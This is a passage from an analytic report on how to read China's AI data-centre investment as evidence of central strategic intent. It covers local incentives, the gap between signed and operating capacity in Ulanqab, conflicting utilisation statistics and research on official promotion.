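# Inferring strategic intent from investment in China's state-guided economy

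## Who decides on investment in China, and what intent means

In China's state-guided economy, the national leadership names the industries it wants to grow, and local governments, state-owned companies, investment funds, banks and private companies then decide what to build, where, and with whose money. Analysts often read the very large sums that result as a record of what the leadership wants. Artificial intelligence is the latest field to be read this way. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* includes a forecast that 13 Chinese companies will put 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) into AI capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips, in 2026, about double the 2025 figure.

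By the middle of 2026 China had more than 500 working data centres built around AI chips, which Chinese documents call intelligent computing centres, and nearly 400 more were under construction or planned. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) takes that count from the National Data Administration, the central data regulator, and adds an industry estimate that the centres use only about 30% of their computing power. Yet the companies with the best-known models were running short of computing power. In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers for its Kimi K3 model, days after releasing it, because demand had nearly reached its capacity, as Shen reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (2026). In mid-November users of DeepSeek, another leading lab, began to hit limits on its chat service, according to Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026).

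Idle machines and a shortage of computing power can coexist because computing power is not interchangeable. Liang (2026) explains in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* that advanced capacity is scarce, while weaker chips sit underused because of incompatible software and poor matching of supply to demand. An industry executive in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* adds that machines that are busy at peak hours stand idle at night, and that places with cheap power lack customers.

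How empty the centres are is disputed. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, who track more than 1,000 facilities building by building, regard "China is empty" as a lazy assumption. They point out that published estimates of the country's capacity differ fifteenfold. The industry ministry's utilisation rate of 71.4% (Xinhua, *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*, 2026) covers computing facilities of every kind, so it does not show how heavily AI centres are used.

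No single actor decided on the spending on AI data centres, so it doesn't prove what Beijing intends. An analyst can't conclude from the 500 data centres that Beijing is racing to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, or from the idle ones that it isn't serious.

### The actors

"The centre" is shorthand for the Communist Party leadership, the State Council (China's cabinet) and the national ministries, including the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. The levels of government below the centre are made up of 31 provincial-level units, 333 prefectures (most of them cities), 2,853 counties and 40,497 townships (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025, *Laboratories of Autocracy*). Each of these units has a head of government, such as a mayor, and a party secretary, who ranks higher.

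The party's Organization Department manages promotion and demotion throughout the hierarchy, and in practice each party committee picks most of the leaders one level below it. County leaders therefore have to impress city and provincial leaders far more than those in Beijing.

Public finance is less centralised. Local governments do roughly 85% of China's public spending but collect only about half of its budget revenue, and they fill the gap with transfers from the centre, land sales and borrowing. Much of the borrowing goes through local state investment companies, which local governments own and use to borrow and build. Another channel is the government guidance fund, set up with state money to attract other capital and invest it in industries the government favours.

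| Actor | Who chooses its leaders | Where its investment money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Provinces, cities and counties | The party committee one level up | Local taxes, central transfers, land sales, bonds |
| Central state-owned companies, such as China Mobile | The centre | Revenue, bank loans, share sales |
| Local state investment companies | The local government that owns them | Loans, bonds, land and cash from the owner |
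| Government guidance funds | The sponsoring government, which often hires a manager | State budgets, state companies, banks, some private investors |
| Banks | The centre for the big national banks; local governments have a large say in many regional ones | Deposits and bonds |
| Private companies, such as Alibaba and Moonshot | Founders and shareholders | Revenue, share sales, bank loans |

Approval is mostly local as well. A government that pays for a project has to approve it. A company using its own money usually only has to register the project with the local planning office, unless that type of project is on a national list requiring formal consent. Most AI data centres can therefore be built without anyone in Beijing weighing that particular project against other uses of the money.

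Local state investment companies matter most for the little-used centres. According to 赛格大道, they bear most of the cost of local computing projects and were deep in debt before they started. Private companies are further from the state, but they still need land, electricity, licences and often loans, all of which officials can influence.

### From a plan in Beijing to a server hall

A policy signal is a speech, plan, directive or pilot by which the centre tells lower levels and companies what it favours or discourages. The national five-year plan for 2021–25, in which the leadership made the digital economy a priority, set off much of the building in computing. Planners then designated eight national computing hubs and ten data centre clusters under a programme called "East Data, West Computing", which steers work from the crowded coast to inland regions with cheaper power. By the end of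 the plan period, more than 30 "computing towns" had appeared, according to CCTV's *744万亿次、80亿人、100亿元 “数”说澎湃算力为经济发展积蓄强劲新动力*. The data regulator has since renewed the signal, promising in a May work plan to speed up development of a national computing network, according to China Daily's *China to speed up development of nationwide computing network* (2026).

Some cities respond to such a signal by adding their own money. Officials in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, used the national programme to attract data centres. They now set aside 128 million yuan a year for the industry, including 50 million in vouchers that help customers pay for computing, and have created a 3 billion yuan fund for computing, AI and related fields, according to 廉 (2026). Jiujiang, a smaller city on the Yangtze, started from a national pilot for fast access to computing. Its leaders wrote a 2026–28 plan that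 makes AI a core industry, offered subsidies for computing and electricity, and set up a 2 billion yuan guidance fund. The fund has paid out just over half, mainly for power and computing infrastructure, and the city has an AI data centre, according to 张 and 徐 (2026). Both accounts are promotional newspaper features, so they are poor evidence of results, though they do show fairly well what city leaders want their superiors to notice.

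The same thing happens further down the hierarchy. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the authorities announced a 100-billion-yuan computing park on a barren island in Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 named AI in their own five-year plans for 2026–30, and 257 named the "low-altitude economy" of drones and light aircraft.

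赛格大道, who cites those counts, argues that the central government wants a capability, computing power that foreign governments cannot cut off, but that local officials turn this into a construction goal. Officials who want credit for serving the central goal need something to deliver and count, so they report money invested, racks installed and theoretical computing speed. The companies that might rent the machines care about other numbers, such as card-hours (a card-hour is one AI chip available or in use for one hour) and the cost of each answer a model produces. The two sets of numbers need not agree. This is a commentator's interpretation, but it accounts for continued building despite published figures on idle capacity, which bad execution alone does not.

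### How much the centre leaves open

Local governments in China have decided a lot of policy themselves, at least historically. Luo and colleagues traced 115,679 policies that Chinese cities carried out between 2004 and 2020. Local governments had started 82% of them, and the central government later took up about a quarter of those. When the central government started a policy, it mostly let local governments choose whether and when to join, and on average fewer than 16 of the 333 prefectures had adopted the policy three years later. Those that did adopt it rewrote it heavily. On a scale from 0 (completely different wording) to 1 (identical wording), local versions averaged 0.14 when compared with the central text.

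Control over policy has shifted from local governments towards Beijing under Xi Jinping. Since 2013 the share of top-down policies (those the central government starts or explicitly promotes and local governments then adopt) in local portfolios has risen by 40%, and local governments have adopted central initiatives at nearly three times the earlier rate. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a change in what earns officials promotion.

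Industrial policy shows a similar division of labour. Stanford SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a summary of research by the economists Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu, covers 768,000 documents from 2000 to 2022. The central government issued 13% of them, provinces 45% and cities 39%. Cities also use subsidies more often, in 48% of their policies against 25% of the central government's. The central government's real influence must be larger than 13%, however, because a count of documents gives a city notice the same weight as a State Council plan, and one national plan can lead to hundreds of city notices.

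The wording of a directive matters too. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *CAPC-CG*, sort central directives by the message that local officials receive:

- "No, you cannot."
- "You may or may not."
- "Yes, do it flexibly."
- "Yes, you can."
- "Yes, you must."

A project that the central government required a city to build tells an observer something about the centre's intent, while one it merely allowed is mostly evidence of the city's intent. If a city starts a scheme on its own and Beijing neither vetoes nor endorses it, the most an observer can infer is that Beijing tolerates the scheme, and it may simply not have been paying attention.

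The central government appears to have more control over location. 高 and 向 (2026) report in *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* that at the end of July 2026 more than 85% of the country's AI computing capacity was in the eight national hubs and three further zones where computing and electricity are developed together. Capacity is thus far less scattered than a count of 500 centres suggests. It is harder to say how much of this concentration comes from companies following the government's direction. Ulanqab, a fast-growing computing city in Inner Mongolia, has official support, but it also has cheap electricity and is close to Beijing, so companies might well have gone there without a national plan.

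### What counts as strategic intent

Strategic intent is a goal that the national leadership would make sacrifices to reach. The definition includes sacrifice because leaders praise a great many industries, and praising an industry requires little of them. A goal that they would drop as soon as it got in the way of controlling local debt is a preference rather than strategic intent.

Local aims are easy to mistake for Beijing's strategic intent. Jiujiang's leaders may want jobs, tax revenue and a project that provincial officials will notice, without having any view on who builds the world's best AI model. Companies also have their own aims. Alibaba rents out computing power, and its chief executive says that almost no chips in its cloud servers sit idle, which is reason enough to buy more regardless of what Beijing thinks.

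An outcome that nobody chose is harder to spot. Suppose a hundred mayors each reasonably conclude that their city could fill one AI data centre. If they all build one but there are only enough customers for forty, the country ends up with a glut that no mayor wanted and no ministry ordered. To an outside observer, though, the national total looks planned.

Local, commercial and national aims often overlap, since officials and companies pick projects partly because the central leadership favours them. Distinguishing these aims still helps predict whether investment will continue, because a city that builds for tax revenue will stop when the revenue disappoints, while a leadership with strategic intent will look for the money to carry on.

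### Reading goals from choices

Economists use revealed preference, an idea Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, to infer what an actor wants from what it chooses when it has other options. If a woman pays 40 yuan for a taxi home from work, knowing that a bus would have cost 2 yuan and taken half an hour longer, an observer can conclude that the extra speed and comfort were worth at least 38 yuan to her that evening.

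Small changes to the story invalidate the inference. If her employer booked the taxi, the choice shows what the employer wanted. If she had never heard of the bus, her choice doesn't show that she preferred the taxi to it. If the company paid the fare, the 38 yuan wasn't a cost to her. And if her manager, who likes staff to look busy, was standing at the door, she may have hailed the taxi to make an impression.

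Investment in China strains the method at each of these points:

- The method needs one decision-maker, but a single data centre in Hohhot may owe its existence to central planners who drew the map, city officials who offered the vouchers, a bank that lent the money and a company that took the space.
- It needs alternatives that the observer knows about, and outsiders seldom learn which projects a city turned down, or which chips a company would have bought had US export controls allowed it.
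- It needs a chooser who bears the cost, whereas officials who launch a project can leave the debt to a local state investment company and to whoever holds their post next.
- It needs a chooser who is not disguising goals to please a superior, and an official who depends on superiors for promotion has every reason to present an ordinary property project as a contribution to national AI strength.

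An investment is evidence of strategic intent only to the extent that it would have been less likely without that intent. Many local data centres would probably have been built anyway. Decisions made closer to the central government are more informative. Rhodium Group expects state-led investment, even if it becomes more aggressive, to stay focused on chips rather than on the labs that build frontier models. Because the money is largely the state's own and could clearly go to the labs instead, that choice would suggest that the leadership puts self-sufficiency in chips ahead of paying for the best model. But the state may also see less need to fund the labs because they can raise money from shareholders.

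## Check how much of an announced investment was built and used

An analyst has to find out how much of an investment exists before asking whose intent it reflects. Press reports may describe the same data centre at any of seven stages, and its size usually shrinks from each stage to the next.

| Stage | What has happened | Who usually publishes the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Someone has named a project and a price | City governments, companies, conference organisers |
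| Signed | A company and a local government have an agreement, often only a framework | City investment and data bureaus |
| Funded | Planners have approved the project, and owners or lenders are paying for it | Planning offices, company accounts, bond documents |
| Built | The halls and racks are standing | Local governments, contractors, satellite analysts |
| Powered | The site has electricity and working equipment | Energy bureaus, data centre operators |
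| Sold | Customers have rented the space or the computing time | Listed operators, cloud companies |
| Running | Chips are working on customers' jobs | Research institutes, cloud companies |

The early figures tend to be high because signing an agreement is easy and creates few firm commitments. A signed total normally includes every later phase of a project, even those that depend on finding customers for the first. City officials also have career reasons to publish the largest number they can defend. The failed chip plant in Wuhan is still described as a 128 billion yuan project, although that was the announced price and the full amount was never spent.

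Company announcements have the same weakness. Pingzhi Information, a listed company that moved from e-books into computing, reported more than 2.2 billion yuan of computing orders. But only three of the nine winning bids it announced had become formal contracts, according to 虎嗅's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026).

State news agencies may report different totals for the same announced investments, even before construction starts. Companies signed 12 projects worth 186.46 billion yuan at a green computing conference in Inner Mongolia in August 2026, according to Xinhua figures cited in The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. China News Service counted 13 projects worth 136.1 billion yuan, about 50 billion yuan less, at what appears to be the same event, as 钛媒体's *2026绿色算力大会签约13个项目，总投资1361亿元* (2026) reports.

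### Ulanqab, from signature to server

The Inner Mongolian city of Ulanqab shows how far apart the stages can be. The most quoted figures come from 经济参考报's *内蒙古乌兰察布* (2026), an article in a Xinhua-run newspaper. By mid-October the city had signed 109 computing projects, totaling more than 7 million racks and more than 25 gigawatts (GW) of IT load, the power the servers themselves can draw.

A month later, *风光蓄势 绿算潮起* (王, 张 and 彭 2026), a dispatch for Xinhua's website, repeated those totals. Neither article gives the number of racks built or operating. Instead, they give the computing power in operation, which was 190,000 petaflops in October and 220,000 in November (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). Other reports on the city give about 800,000 racks built, 500,000 operating, and an operating load of 1.3 GW. These numbers are plausible, since 500,000 racks at China's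 standard 2.5 kilowatts each would draw 1.25 GW, but they are less well sourced than the signed totals.

虎嗅's *什么是乌兰察布？* (2026) puts Ulanqab's signed investment at more than 500 billion yuan, over four times the city's annual economic output. *【走一线 改文风】冬季不停工 乌兰察布算力项目建设忙* (2026), from the regional party newspaper 内蒙古日报, reports that 34 computing projects have passed review, with a load of 6.6 GW and an approved investment of 130.8 billion yuan. By mid-November, builders had started on 30 of them and spent 30.4 billion yuan.

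| Stage in Ulanqab | IT load | Racks | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | Over 25 GW | Over 7 million | Over 500bn yuan |
| Approved | 6.6 GW (26%) | – | 130.8bn yuan (26%) |
| Built, or money spent | – | About 800,000 (11%) | 30.4bn yuan (6%) |
| Operating | About 1.3 GW (5%) | About 500,000 (7%) | – |
| In use (2025) | About 0.8 GW (3%) | – | – |

The percentages are shares of the signed total. They are upper limits because the signed totals are minimums, and they are rough because the dates differ by some months and the 34 approved projects may not include older centres that are already open. About a quarter of what the city signed has passed review, and about a twentieth is operating.

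The share of committed capacity that is online fell because companies signed new projects much faster than anyone can build, so it doesn't show that 95% of projects failed. 腾讯财经's *草原上的“Token工厂”* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs figures of 3.3 GW of commitments in July 2025 and 12.5 GW in June 2026. About 1.2 GW was online in 2025, which was 36% of the July 2025 commitments, 10% of those from June 2026 and less than 5% of the October total. To measure the failure rate, an analyst would have to check what has happened to projects signed in, say, 2023, and nobody seems to have published that.

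The Goldman figures also explain the 12.5 GW that 赛格大道 gives as the city's operating and planned capacity, which is the sum of what companies had committed to by June. Only about a tenth of that was online, so leaving out the word "planned" overstates the city's working capacity about tenfold.

It is less clear how the total then doubled to 25 GW in four months. The city had signed 89 projects by the end of June, according to 凤凰网's *内蒙这座被低估的草原小城，挤满了互联网大厂* (2026), so it added 20. 科技日报's *内蒙古乌兰察布* (2026) reports that in August one district signed more than 5 GW, and ByteDance's cloud business signed for a centre of about 1 GW. That leaves roughly half of the increase unexplained. The city may count agreements that Goldman Sachs left out. In mid-October 草原云's *云起乌兰察布，乘势！* (2026), from an official regional outlet, still gave "over 5 million" racks. At the standard 2.5 kilowatts each, 5 million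 racks come to exactly 12.5 GW, so the outlet may have been using the June total.

Ulanqab's signed projects total 25 GW. Goldman Sachs expects China's online data centre capacity to grow by the same amount, from 28 GW in 2025 to 53 GW in 2030. Unless that forecast is far too low, much of the capacity signed in Ulanqab will not be running by 2030.

### Checks that don't depend on the city

Electricity use is harder to inflate than the total for signed projects, because somebody has to pay for the electricity. Ulanqab's computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and will use an estimated 9 billion in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026). That is an average draw of about 0.5 GW in 2025 and 1 GW in 2026, including cooling. For the first half of 2026, 腾讯财经 gives 3.3 billion kilowatt-hours, or about 0.76 GW. These numbers fit well with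 an operating load of 1.3 GW, some of it unused, but not with one of 12.5 GW.

Satellite images offer another check. The research group Epoch AI uses images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power a site can support. Its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts one of the city's campuses, possibly used by ByteDance, at 221 megawatts in October, about a sixth of the city's operating load. Epoch AI expects the campus to reach 700 megawatts by the third quarter of 2027.

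Epoch AI values the campus at $8.4 billion including its chips, or about 255 billion yuan per gigawatt. The 34 projects that Ulanqab's planners approved average 20 billion yuan per gigawatt, about a thirteenth as much. The approved sums probably cover land, buildings, power and cooling, while tenants bring the servers. So the local figure overstates how much is being built, since most of it is still only planned, and also leaves out most of the cost of a working AI data centre.

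Other claims mix planned and operating capacity in a single sentence. 王 and colleagues describe a campus run by the energy company Envision as in production since August, at a scale of a million chips and a million petaflops. In the same article, they give the whole city's operating capacity as 220,000 petaflops, so the campus figures must be what Envision plans to have there.

At least part of the gap between what has been signed and what is running in Ulanqab comes from projects still waiting to be built, rather than from a lack of customers. *乌兰察布AI基建有多疯狂* (2026), which carries reporting by the business outlet LatePost, describes clients who once accepted a year of construction and now ask for two or three months, because chips worth billions of yuan would otherwise sit idle. One project manager faces a penalty of 500,000 yuan for each day of delay. An Envision executive told 腾讯财经 that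 most of the capacity may not arrive until after 2028, since power lines and other infrastructure take time to build. *我的五线老家成了“Token之都”* (2026), published by 虎嗅, reports that many projects are still at the paperwork stage and that the earliest of these will open at the end of 2027.

### Three national measures of use

The national figures people quote, 71.4%, 36.8% and about 30%, measure different things.

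The industry ministry's figure of 71.4% is rack occupancy, the share of available server racks that hold installed equipment. It covers ordinary data centres as well as AI ones, and a rack counts as occupied even if nobody uses the machines in it.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, found that AI data centres had about 3.8 billion card-hours available in 2025 and that customers used 1.4 billion of them, or 36.8%. This figure measures only the time chips were in use, so a chip that works slowly for an hour counts as much as one that works at full speed.

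The base of this figure seems small. A chip can offer at most 8,760 hours a year, so 3.8 billion card-hours equals the full-year capacity of about 430,000 chips. China reported AI capacity of 1.88 million petaflops in March 2026. If 430,000 chips supplied all of it, each would have to be about four times as fast as Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of a few years ago, and few chips in China come close to that speed. The institute's count therefore probably omits much of the country's AI computing, perhaps including machines that big companies run for themselves.

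The third figure compares the work chips do with the work they could do in theory. The research institute of the server maker Inspur puts the average at about 30%. Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud arrives at the same number from two parts, as *警惕算力泡沫* explains:

theoretical speed × 0.6 (how fast the chips run) × 0.5 (how fully they are loaded) = 30% of theoretical speed

Suppose a centre has 100 chips. If half of them are in use on average, and those run at 60% of their rated speed, the centre produces as much as 30 chips running constantly at their rated speed. Even a centre with every chip booked would fall well short of its rated output. When thousands of chips train one model together, some sit idle until others finish, and losing 0.1% of the data packets on the network can cut their efficiency by about half.

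| Figure | Share of what | Which facilities | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.4% | Racks that hold equipment | Computing facilities of all kinds | June 2026 |
| 36.8% | Available card-hours that customers used | AI data centres, probably only some | 2025 |
| About 30% | Theoretical computing speed | AI data centres, on average | Published 2026 |

Multiplying the three figures gives 8%, but this is not the share of its AI capacity that China uses. The racks in the first figure are mostly not the racks that hold the chips in the other two. The 30% also already allows for chips without work, so multiplying it by 36.8% subtracts much of the same idle time twice.

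Multiplying percentages is valid when each applies to the portion counted by the previous one, at the same site and time. 虎嗅's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) gives an example from the newspaper 科技日报. At a centre for about 1,000 chips in a western city, less than half of the racks held equipment, and the installed servers were less than 30% used. The centre was therefore delivering less than 15% of what it would with every rack filled and fully used, and it cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

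International comparisons go wrong in the same way. *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026), a commentary by a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, compares China's 36.8% with a vacancy rate of about 1% in North American data centres. The vacancy rate measures unrented space, so it excludes chips that American tenants leave idle in space they have rented. The comparable Chinese figure would be the share of space in commercial data centres that is unrented.

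### The claim that 80% of capacity is idle

In May 2026, JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report on US–China competition in AI, cited estimates that as many as 80% of China's data centres may be sitting idle. The number has been widely repeated since, but it was already more than a year old when the report cited it. The report's footnote leads to a March 2025 article in *MIT Technology Review*.

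The claim's subject also changed between the magazine and the bank. The magazine's headline is about hundreds of AI data centres built to catch the AI boom, whereas the bank's sentence is about China's data centres in general. 虎嗅 objects to this because ordinary server hosting, cloud computing, supercomputers and AI data centres are different businesses, so one idle rate for all of them isn't meaningful. If "idle" meant empty, the claim would also contradict the ministry's 71.4%.

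The objection to the bank's 80% figure is right, but the critic who raised it agrees that many local AI centres are hardly used. The bank's explanation has received less attention than the figure. It argues that China is good at constructing buildings and installing power and cooling, but cannot get enough advanced AI servers to fill them. A centre that is empty for that reason is weak evidence about demand.

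### Which centres are busy

The average of 30% varies widely by owner, according to 郭. The three state telecom companies hold 28% of the market and make money on it overall. The big public clouds hold 25% and are close to profit. Specialised computing companies hold 22%. Their leading projects rent out 70–80% of their capacity before opening, but many small companies lose heavily. Platforms owned by local governments hold the remaining quarter. These platforms and the small specialised companies have most of the idle machines.

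The brand of chip matters at least as much. Centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips run close to full, and customers have booked their new capacity in advance. Most centres with chips from smaller makers, whose software is less developed, stand idle. A national network already connects 578 pools of computing power, but linking idle centres to busy ones is of limited help because efficiency drops sharply when a job runs across different makes of chip.

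Size gives a less tidy picture:

| Size of centre | Reported use |
|---|---|
| 10,000 chips or more | Over 70% of racks filled, but servers only 25–40% used |
| Around 1,000 chips | 60–85% at the best; 25–45% at most state-owned and western ones |
| Under 500 chips | Mostly loss-making, apart from a few with government or other reliable customers |

The top row shows server use of only 25–40% at the largest clusters, even though they have long-term orders and nationally important work. Low use there can't be taken as a sign of weak demand, as it can at a small municipal centre with no customers.

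Western China has 32.6% of the country's AI computing capacity but only an estimated 11% of the demand, while the east has 55.9% of the capacity and 74% of the demand. Distance is part of the problem, because a signal from some regions takes up to 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, too long for services that must respond immediately. Training a model doesn't require quick responses, so it can move west for cheap power while the everyday running of models moves closer to users, according to a source in Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). Many centres date from 2023 and 2024, when their backers expected a lot of training work. Demand then shifted towards running finished models, which left some centres in the wrong place with the wrong equipment.

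Ulanqab is an exception to the western pattern. About two thirds of its online capacity was in use in 2025, and it is close enough to Beijing for a signal to make the round trip in 4.2 milliseconds. At the top of the market, the computing company Paratera reports using 90–95% of its capacity, according to *警惕算力泡沫*.

### Which figure answers which question

Announced and signed totals show what local officials want noticed and where companies may build, but they are poor evidence of capacity. Powered capacity, preferably with the type of chip, is the figure to use for estimating how much computing power China has. Sales and advance bookings are a better guide to demand. Chip utilisation is mainly useful for judging how well a centre works, and only when compared with similar centres.

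The funding stage matters most for inferring strategic intent, because intent requires someone to bear a cost. But the total spent is not enough without knowing who spent it. The 30.4 billion yuan spent in Ulanqab came from both state telecom companies and private businesses, and a private developer's spending on a project that already has a tenant is no evidence of what the leadership would sacrifice.

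Low use is even weaker evidence of intent. If the leadership were determined to have AI computing that foreign governments could not cut off, it would back Chinese chips before their software was ready, and many of those chips would stand idle for some years. Many would also stand idle if the leadership cared little and cities built the centres for their own reasons. New centres also need time to fill, whoever wanted them. 郭 puts the payback period for the largest clusters at six to eight years, with a high risk of losses in the first two or three.

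How the central government responds once it knows about the idle machines is more informative than their utilisation rate, which doesn't show that response. It could pay for the software that would make them usable, direct work to them, stop new building, or leave their owners to absorb the loss, and each choice would require Beijing to give up something different.

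## Work out what local officials gain from a project

A mayor can benefit from an AI data centre that loses money. Officials get most of their gains from a project during construction, and they have often moved to other posts by the time the accounts show a loss. Before treating a local project as a sign of what Beijing wants, an analyst therefore has to estimate how much its sponsors stood to gain whether or not Beijing wanted it.

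Construction adds to a city's GDP in the year the work takes place, even if nobody later rents the building. Servers from another province add little to the city's GDP, because most of their value was added where they were made. But their full price normally counts towards the city's fixed-asset investment, which officials also report to their superiors. Since the chips in its servers make up most of the cost of an AI data centre, the project adds much more to the investment statistics than to GDP.

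Tax revenue takes longer to arrive. Local governments keep half of the value-added tax and 40% of the corporate income tax that companies pay on their territory, so they gain from a busy data centre run by a profitable company but collect very little from an empty one. The gains from land are harder to generalise about. Cities often sell industrial plots cheaply to attract a company and hope to earn the money back when nearby land becomes more valuable for homes and shops. A data centre employs few people, so it probably raises nearby land values less than a car factory would, but it may help a city to market a whole industrial park.

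A local leader can also show loyalty by backing a project in a field that the central government has named as a priority, and the signing ceremony may be enough to do this.

| Gain | When it comes | Does it need customers? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded investment | During construction | No |
| Recorded output | During construction, then in operation | Only after opening |
| Tax revenue | Mostly after opening | Yes |
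| Land value | When developers expect the area to grow | Not at first |
| Proof of loyalty | From the signing ceremony onwards | Not unless superiors check |

An empty centre fails its sponsors mainly on tax. How much they mind depends on what wins promotion, and researchers disagree about that.

### Growth and connections

Economists often describe Chinese officials as contestants in a promotion tournament, in which leaders of comparable places compete for a few higher posts and superiors choose those whose economies have grown fastest. The best-known evidence is *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005), in which Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou followed 254 provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995. Faster growth made promotion more likely and removal from office less likely, and average growth over a leader's whole term mattered more than growth in the latest year.

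Such a contest makes an unplanned glut more likely, because a mayor whose rivals are all building data centres falls behind them if he doesn't build one, even if he expects most of the centres to lose money.

Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu disputed the link between growth and advancement in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012). They studied how the party ranked the members of its Central Committee, a few hundred of its most senior officials, at the congresses from 1982 to 2002. They did not find that strong growth had brought higher rank at any of them. Ties to top leaders, education and the amount of revenue a province collected did help. If they are right, well-connected officials have less need of showpiece projects, and officials without connections may gain less from them than they hope.

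The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Li and Zhou studied whether provincial leaders were promoted, stayed or left, while Shih and his co-authors studied rank within an elite that also includes ministers and generals. Neither study covers the city leaders who sponsor many of the AI data centres. Luo and colleagues find that city leaders with faster growth were more likely to be promoted throughout 2004–2020, though the link was notably weaker in the later years. This correlation doesn't show that growth earned them promotion, because a patron in Beijing could produce the same pattern by sending a favourite to a city that is about to boom.

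### What has won promotion since 2013

Obedience began to matter more to an official's career as growth came to matter somewhat less. The evidence is a collection of 3.7 million documents gathered by Luo and colleagues, about 422,000 from the central government and the rest from local governments. Every prefecture publishes an annual work report that opens with what the government did in the past year. The researchers took the names of specific policies from that part, not from the promises for the year ahead, and searched for them in documents going back to 1980. They kept names like "river chief scheme" and discarded slogans like "promoting environmental protection". For each remaining policy, they could see who started it and who adopted it later.

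Centrally backed policies rose from about 30% of a prefecture's policies before 2013 to 42% by 2020, a 40% increase in their share that still left them a minority. The number of prefectures that a typical central policy reached within three years rose from about ten to nearly 30, still less than a tenth of all prefectures.

To find out what superiors reward, the researchers gave each leader a score for innovation and another for compliance. For the innovation score, they took each policy that began locally, divided the number of prefectures that eventually adopted it by the leader's place in the order of adoption, and averaged the results. If 60 prefectures adopted a policy, the first leader to adopt it gets 60 for it and the thirtieth gets 2. The compliance score is calculated the same way for policies that began in Beijing, so leaders who adopted those policies early score higher.

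Before 2013, a leader whose innovation score was one standard deviation higher was 8.2% more likely to win promotion, and compliance made no difference. After 2013 the link with innovation disappeared, and a leader with a compliance score one standard deviation higher was 7.8% more likely to move up. Both results hold when the researchers take local growth into account. (Zhejiang had the highest innovation score of any province while Xi Jinping was its party secretary.)

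These effects are modest, and they don't rule out that connections matter. An official may earn a patron's favour by carrying out a central policy early. The researchers also checked whether the leadership used its anti-corruption campaign to punish officials who were slow to act, and found no link between either score and corruption investigations.

Individual leaders explained 30% of the variation in innovation, while the cities they governed explained 6%. The researchers could separate the two effects because officials rotate between cities. When the leader who started a policy left, its spread to other prefectures slowed by 42% and never recovered. An analyst looking at a data centre should find out when the city's party secretary arrived and is due to leave, because the project may have more to do with the secretary's career than with the city.

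For compliance, however, the calendar year explained 31% of the variation, more than the person or the place did, which fits a change in the national political climate. Part of that change came through party bodies called central leading groups, some of which Xi chairs. Luo and colleagues followed six of these groups and found that policymaking in a field generally became more centralised after the leadership set up a group for it.

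### Whether a policy suits the place

A compliant city may still have chosen well, if the industry it was told about happens to fit. Luo and colleagues test this on industrial policies by asking where private money and suppliers already were before the policy arrived. Their investment measure uses company registration records for the preceding ten years:

suitability = (industry's share of past investment in the city) ÷ (industry's share of past investment in the whole country)

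Suppose computing received 3% of the investment in one city and 2% nationally. That city scores 1.5, which means investors have favoured computing more there than elsewhere. A city where computing received 0.5% scores 0.25.

The other measure uses supply chains. It adds up a city's past investment in the industries that supply the one it wants to promote, giving more weight to bigger suppliers. If an industry buys 60% of its inputs from electrical equipment makers and 40% from electronics makers, a city that has invested 10 billion yuan in electrical equipment and 5 billion in electronics scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 billion yuan. The researchers then take the ratio of that figure to the city's strength in other industries and compare it with the same ratio for the whole country.

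Fit made a large difference to results. A policy led to 29% more industrial output, 32% more exports and 19% more patents where the investment score was one standard deviation higher. The gains were smaller with the supply-chain measure, at 8% for output, 1% for exports and 9% for patents. An investment score built from the past choices of state-owned companies instead of private ones did not predict which policies would work.

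Policies that the central government had promoted fitted their cities 18–22% less well than purely local ones. Wind power, for example, did well as a local initiative in the windy north-west, but after 2013 central directives pushed it into provinces such as Hunan and Hubei, where weak wind and poor transmission lines left "ghost wind farms".

The average loss per policy is smaller than that example suggests. Scores vary so widely between cities that a gap of 22% on the investment measure is only about a twelfth of a standard deviation. Based on the output figures above, this gap implies that a typical top-down policy produced 2–3% less output than it would have if it had fit as well as a local one. The losses add up because there are so many policies. The researchers estimate that centralisation after 2013 cost 580 billion yuan a year in industrial output through worse fit, but added 121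 billion because leaders became less reluctant to copy good ideas from rivals. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it leaves out other goals the centre might have.

One of those is security. The central government was more likely than local governments to promote industries on a US government list of critical supply-chain products, but no more likely to choose industries with large world markets or strong long-run growth. An analyst can therefore learn more about Beijing's goals from the choice of industry than from the choice of city. A leadership that wants Chinese chips for security reasons may accept factories in places that private investors would avoid. However, the poorer fit between industries and places remains after the researchers control for these strategic industries.

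### Which cities follow most closely

*Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025), a separate study and the research behind the Stanford summary, finds the same turn towards Beijing. The researchers used large language models to pick out the industrial policies from 3 million government documents. Because models make mistakes with long documents, the researchers made them quote the passages they relied on, combined answers from several models for the most important questions, and checked a random sample by hand.

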